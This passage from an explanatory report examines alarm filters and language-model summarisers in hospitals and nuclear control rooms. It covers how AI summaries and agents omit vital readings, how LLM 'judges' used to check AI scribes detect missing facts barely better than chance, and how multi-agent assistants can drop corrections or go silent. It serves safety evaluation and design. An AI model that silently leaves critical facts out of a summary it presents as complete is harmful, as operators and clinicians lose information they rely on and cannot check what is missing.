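The first remedy is to record every hidden alarm and the signals around it. Hospitals often lack even a basic alarm log. At the Charité, the monitoring system overwrote its alarm records after about 90 days, so researchers had to copy them regularly onto a USB stick.

Experts can then review a random sample of the hidden alarms. Suppose a filter hides 10,000 alarms a month and 50 of them are real. A review of 200 would find one real alarm on average, but would find none 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the hospital would have to review about 600. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours of expert time every month. Even if reviewers check 300 hidden alarms and find no real ones, up to about 100 of that month's 10,000 could still have been real.

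Alternatively, the filter could let through a random 2% of the alarms it would otherwise hide. In this example, the ward would hear about seven extra alarms a day. Staff would respond without knowing which alarms these were, so the hospital would learn what happens when people hear them. Before switching a filter on, a hospital can also run it in the background for some months while nurses still hear every alarm. This gives feedback on every alarm the filter would have hidden in those months, but not on later patients and equipment.

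The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Syed and Yasaei's experiments support strict testing before use. When they chose the most aggressive threshold that had met the 5% limit in past data, it exceeded the limit on new data in two-thirds of runs. When they applied the full statistical correction, the chosen threshold stayed within the limit in every run where one passed. The case for logging and sampling rests mainly on calculations like those above. Van de Ruit recommends alarm dashboards and daily reviews but did not test them.

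A hospital can also leave alarms unfiltered in situations where the filter is known to be weak. Syed and Yasaei note that showing every alarm that comes without a pulse signal would bring back few of the hidden alarms, only about 3% in their tests.

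## Language models that summarise the system for the operator

A learned filter decides separately whether to show each alarm, so a hospital can log every alarm the filter hides and have experts review a sample. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead read the whole alarm list and summarise it for the operator in a few sentences. The model selects, merges and interprets the alarms in one step, and the operator cannot see what it left out.

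Given the ten messages from the invented feedwater failure, a model might write: "The main feedwater pump tripped, and the falling steam generator level then tripped the reactor. The auxiliary feedwater pump has started." Both sentences are true, but they leave out the alarm for low auxiliary flow, which means that the steam generator is boiling dry. They merge four of the other messages into a short account of causes, report a fifth and omit four that can wait.

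The badly written rule described earlier would hide the same alarm every time, and an engineer who found the mistake could correct it. A language model may include the alarm in one summary and omit it from the next. Its summary also reads like a complete account, whereas a shortened alarm list looks like a selection.

Researchers use the term *hallucination* for a statement that the record does not support. If the model had written that auxiliary feedwater was restoring the level, the operator could have checked that claim against the level gauge, but an *omission* gives the operator no statement to check.

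### A model that explains another program's diagnosis

One precaution is to let the language model explain a diagnosis but not make it. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, did this with PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults using the laws of physics. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes how the laboratory connected PRO-AID to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

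Like the balance displays described earlier, PRO-AID relies on equations that healthy equipment must satisfy. If the two sides of an equation differ by more than measurement error can explain, something the equation depends on is faulty. Comparing several equations narrows the search. Suppose the first equation uses thermometers A, B and C, the second uses A and B, and the third uses B and C. If the first two fail and the third holds, the fault is in A, because a fault in B would make all three fail and a fault in C would make the first and third fail.

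In a test, staff at an Argonne facility that circulates liquid sodium added 10 °C to one thermometer's output. About a minute later five equations failed, in a pattern that pointed to that thermometer. GPT-4 correctly identified the faulty thermometer, listed the five equations and explained that the other faults would have produced different patterns.

Even this short demonstration contains possible omissions. The diagnosed fault was F6, and GPT-4 listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9 as ruled out, but the paper does not explain why F5 is missing. GPT-4 also ended its first answer with a list of the sensors involved, which left out four "virtual sensors" it had just mentioned. PRO-AID calculates the values of these from other measurements. Leaving them out makes sense if the operator wants instruments to inspect, but a virtual sensor is only as reliable as the equipment and readings behind it.

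Neither gap affected the diagnosis, which is the main advantage of this design. A plant could show PRO-AID's own output beside the explanation so that operators could compare the two. But Dave and colleagues tested only one fault and did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone. Argonne National Laboratory also lists simulator studies with nuclear operators and work on data from two US utilities, but it gives no figures for operators' performance and does not claim that any crew uses PRO-AID in a working control room.

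### A model that chooses what to look up

An *agent* is a language model that can call other programs (known as function calling), read the results and decide what to do next. *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) applies this method to a simulated reactor. The model might, for example, request a pressure reading, look up a procedure and then request a second reading.

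In *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested a language model agent on two tasks in a reactor simulator. In the first, the agent had to respond to an abnormal concentration of boron, a neutron absorber that helps control the reactor. It had access to a prediction program and reference documents. In the second, it had to write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. They concluded that the agent could carry out commands and adjust operating settings, which goes well beyond explaining a diagnosis.

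This design can lose information at two points. The agent may never request the auxiliary flow reading, or it may request it but leave it out of its answer. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time at each step, the reading reaches the operator only about 90% of the time. A log of the agent's requests would reveal the first omission but not the second.

Language-model assistants for nuclear operators are still largely experimental. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Texas A&M University connected ChatGPT to a test rig with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The assistant turns sensor data and simulation results into plain-language analysis and safety recommendations. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, 2026) quotes a 2025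 International Atomic Energy Agency guide that describes the nuclear industry's use of AI as "early-stage adoption".

Nuclear plants also have fewer models to choose from than other businesses, because utilities often cannot send plant documents to an outside company and so need a model that runs on their own computers. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested one such model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, on 14 past exams in reactor fundamentals. It passed none at first, but passed eight after extra training on similar questions and with handbooks to consult. The exams do not cover emergency procedures, and a model that passes them may still write incomplete summaries.

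### What AI-written medical summaries leave out

Hospitals already use language models to summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three such tools, from Stanford, Penn Medicine and the records company Epic. It also cites two evaluations in which omissions were more common than hallucinations. In one, from 2026, clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 summaries. In the other, from 2025, 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

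Lin and colleagues developed software that searches for omissions. They started with 5,000 hospital stays that clinicians had summarised themselves. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, compared every sentence in the patients' notes with the clinician's summary and recorded whether the summary covered it. A second, smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a clinician would want covered. For each new AI-written summary, the software picks the 100 most important sentences in the notes, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. Any that it doesn't cover are possible omissions.

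In the main test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, summarised 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most important possible omissions from each summary. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed by at least one clinician.

That average could be too high because it includes omissions that only one clinician considered important. The clinicians also read a language model's short explanation of each item, which may have made the item seem more significant. The average could be too low because the clinicians saw only ten items per summary, and there may have been other omissions. A typical stay in the test data had about 595 sentences, and clinicians' summaries covered about 220 of them at least indirectly. Checking 100 sentences therefore leaves most of these unchecked, although hospital notes are quite repetitive.

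The software also learns from what clinicians wrote in the past, much as the Charité's alarm labels came from what staff did. If clinicians rarely mentioned an important kind of finding, the software learns to treat it as unimportant.

People's notes are incomplete too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one significant discrepancy, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. The most common discrepancy was a missing fact. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can properly leave things out, but they classed a third of the discrepancies in the first collection as critical. These results make it hard to argue that AI-written notes are worse than the notes they replace. However, the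 next doctor may have only the note to rely on, unlike the doctor who wrote it after hearing the patient.

### Whether anyone notices the gap

Checking a summary properly requires reading the full record, which takes the time the summary was meant to save. Hospitals and software companies therefore often use a second language model, called a judge, to do the checking. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges are good enough to check the work of "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note.

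The main test used notes that had been checked against transcripts of the consultations, not notes written by scribes. The researchers made copies with one error each and counted how often the judge scored the faulty copy lower. Eight versions of the judge scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when the error was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not solve the problem.

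The judge did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, instead of answering the question "Is anything missing?" The more sensitive of two methods flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes.

If 300 of 1,000 notes had an omission, this judge would flag 111 of them, along with 43 complete notes, so a flag is worth following up. The absence of a flag is little reassurance, because 189 of the 846 unflagged notes would still have an omission. That is 22%, compared with 30% of all notes before the check.

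A control room already has part of such a list in its minimum inventory and emergency procedures, which identify readings the crew needs, such as whether feedwater is reaching the steam generator. A program could check a summary for these readings and add any that were missing. This would have caught the omission in the feedwater example, but it would not catch a fact that nobody had thought to list.

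There is less evidence about human readers. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors for doctors to find. The doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so people may not share the judges' particular weakness, though both detection rates could be low.

The hospital evaluations suggest that readers may miss omissions. Clinicians who reviewed 147 summaries found about 0.3 omissions per summary, while those who worked from the software's list of possible omissions confirmed 5.6 per summary. The summaries and standards differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it is plausible that people find more omissions when they have a list of possible ones to check.

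None of the nuclear studies described above tested whether operators notice what a summary leaves out. An operator can still see the plant's gauges and alarms, which is an advantage over a doctor reading a chart, but has less time, since a doctor can usually return to the record later.

### Old data, lost corrections and silence

Several assistants can also work together, with one following alarms, another finding procedures and a third summarising what the operators say. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) examines how such a group could fail in a nuclear plant. The paper is a design argument based on earlier research and does not report an experiment.

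The first problem is that a language model works from a snapshot of the plant, so its answer leaves out anything that changes while it writes. In the feedwater example, the auxiliary pump starts after 40 seconds and the low-flow alarm comes at 55. If an assistant takes its snapshot at 45 seconds and needs 15 seconds to write, its answer appears at 60 seconds and reports a running pump with no sign of trouble, which was accurate when the assistant began writing. Hildebrandt recommends timestamping every reading, warning when an answer relies on old data, and cancelling answers that later events have made obsolete.

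Summaries can also leave out disagreements. One assistant may assume that a pump is available while another has established that it is not, and a third may summarise their work as if they agreed. Summaries can leave out corrections too. If an operator tells the assistants to disregard a faulty gauge and the next summary omits that instruction, an assistant working from the summary may start using the gauge again.

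Hildebrandt's remedy is a summary with fixed sections for decisions, open questions and unresolved disagreements. It should give the source and time of each item, and separate what the instruments show from what somebody has inferred. An empty "disagreements" section is easier to question than a smooth paragraph that mentions no disagreements. But the language model can still leave a disagreement out.

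Silence is harder to interpret with several assistants than with one. A silent assistant may have checked the alarms and found nothing new, left the question to another assistant, or stopped working. If every assistant leaves the question to another, the operator may believe that one of them is checking the alarms when none is. Hildebrandt therefore wants an assistant with nothing to add to record a "pass" and the reason for it.

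Seven assistants that each report once a minute would produce 420 messages an hour. Hildebrandt suggests logging the passes without letting them set off further messages. This keeps the conversation manageable, but an operator who wants to know whether the alarm assistant is still working would have to open the log, as with a list of suppressed alarms. A fixed display of each assistant's status and the time of its last data would avoid that.

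An operator who returns after a break needs more than a transcript. Hildebrandt proposes letting operators ask what has changed since a given time, what the assistants disagree about and which assumptions are out of date. He also suggests testing whether operators can work out the state of the plant from these answers, how long that takes and how often the summaries leave something out. For a simple question, he considers a single assistant easier to check and supervise than several.

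### A checklist assistant in the cockpit

Pilots raised similar concerns about a much simpler assistant. For *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Aeronautical Journal, 2026), Saunders, Blundell and colleagues interviewed four pilots after they had used a prototype in a simulator. The prototype followed a script and did not use a language model, so the study provides no evidence about AI-written text. It does show what pilots want to know when they work with an automated assistant.

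In the test, the second pilot was incapacitated and the oil in one engine overheated. The assistant worked through the checklist for shutting down the engine, pausing before each action so the pilot could intervene. A screen showed completed steps in green, remaining ones in amber and the current one in white with a countdown. In some runs, a recorded voice read out the steps or the throttle lever moved by itself.

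One pilot complained that "it's not telling you what it's doing", although the screen listed every step. He had to watch the assistant instead of flying, then take over a half-finished checklist without knowing when his part began. He wanted a running account of the assistant's actions. Another pilot wanted the assistant to shut the engine down and then summarise the result. One fixed level of detail cannot satisfy both pilots.

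Several pilots worried that the voice would drown out air traffic control. They preferred to limit speech to important events or be able to turn it off. They disagreed about the length of the pauses. One found the checklist moved on too quickly to monitor, while another warned that a long countdown would draw the pilot's attention away from almost everything else.

The script also did not set the remaining engine to its maximum continuous thrust before shutting down the faulty one, so the aircraft began to drift from its assigned altitude. The screen could show progress through the programmed steps but could not show that this step was missing.

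The prototype could display a timed list of its past actions for a pilot returning to the cockpit, much like the catch-up functions Hildebrandt proposes. The study had only four pilots and used interviews instead of performance scores, so it can identify problems but cannot show how common they are or which design works best.

### Support that changes with the operator's workload

An assistant could also adjust its help when an operator is overloaded. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for nuclear control rooms that estimates workload with a computer model of how people search a screen, remember things and move. A language model separately estimates the chance of human error. The system may help the operator find the right screen if the combined risk is low, but if the risk is high, it can only suggest actions, which the operator must approve first.

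The approval step keeps operators in charge, but it also gives them another decision to make when they are busiest. An operator with no time to examine a suggestion may approve it out of habit, as the Therac-25's operators did when they pressed "P".

The estimates may also arrive too late, because calculating the risk of error takes up to 150 seconds. During the transformer failure described earlier, about 300 alarm events would have occurred in that time.

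Combining several measures into one score can also hide an overload. The system estimated one operator's mental demand, time pressure and effort at 100 out of 100, but the overall score was only 56 because physical demand and frustration were low. A system that offered extra help only for scores above 60 would not have offered it to this operator.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with three graduate students on a reactor simulator, though elsewhere the paper refers to six participants. They report that the predicted times and workload closely matched mouse records and questionnaires. They did not compare how well people worked with and without the adaptive support, so the test does not show that the support helps.

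The Halden operators' objection to changing the level of filtering during an event also applies here. If the system shortens one operator's messages because she is busy, a colleague may assume that she has seen the full version. The screen would at least need to show which version each person is getting.

### Rules and tests for omissions

The 2020 revision of *NUREG-0700*, the US guidance described earlier, comes close to a rule on omission because it limits which alarms a designer may eliminate. But a design that adds a summary to an existing alarm display could meet this guideline even if the summary left out the low auxiliary flow. The alarm would still be in the list, although the operator would have less reason to look there.

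According to Saunders and colleagues, the European regulator EASA holds that cockpit assistants should work with pilots rather than replace them, and that pilots should be able to control them and understand their reasoning. These principles help with what an assistant tells the pilot, but an assistant could explain every sentence of a summary and still leave out a fact the pilot needed.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes Idaho National Laboratory's proposed framework for choosing tests for language models in nuclear plants. The framework lists 24 kinds of evaluation, half automatic and half involving people, which cover a model's life from data preparation to monitoring in service. Boring and colleagues consider human review indispensable when no objective measure can establish whether an answer is complete.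 When they tested a small model that finds and summarises regulatory documents, automatic scores and people's judgements did not always agree. The framework helps developers decide when to test, but it does not yet specify particular tests or pass marks, and it is not a regulation.

US practice also relies on testing the finished control room with a crew. These tests may not reveal a summariser's omissions, because the model may not make any while it is being tested. A model that drops a vital fact from one summary in 50 has a 67% chance of making no such mistake in 20 test runs.

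Researchers could remove a vital fact from some summaries and count how many operators find it on the other displays. A comparison group would work without a summary. If 80% of that group found the fact, compared with 60% of those given an incomplete summary, the researchers would need about 80 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference.
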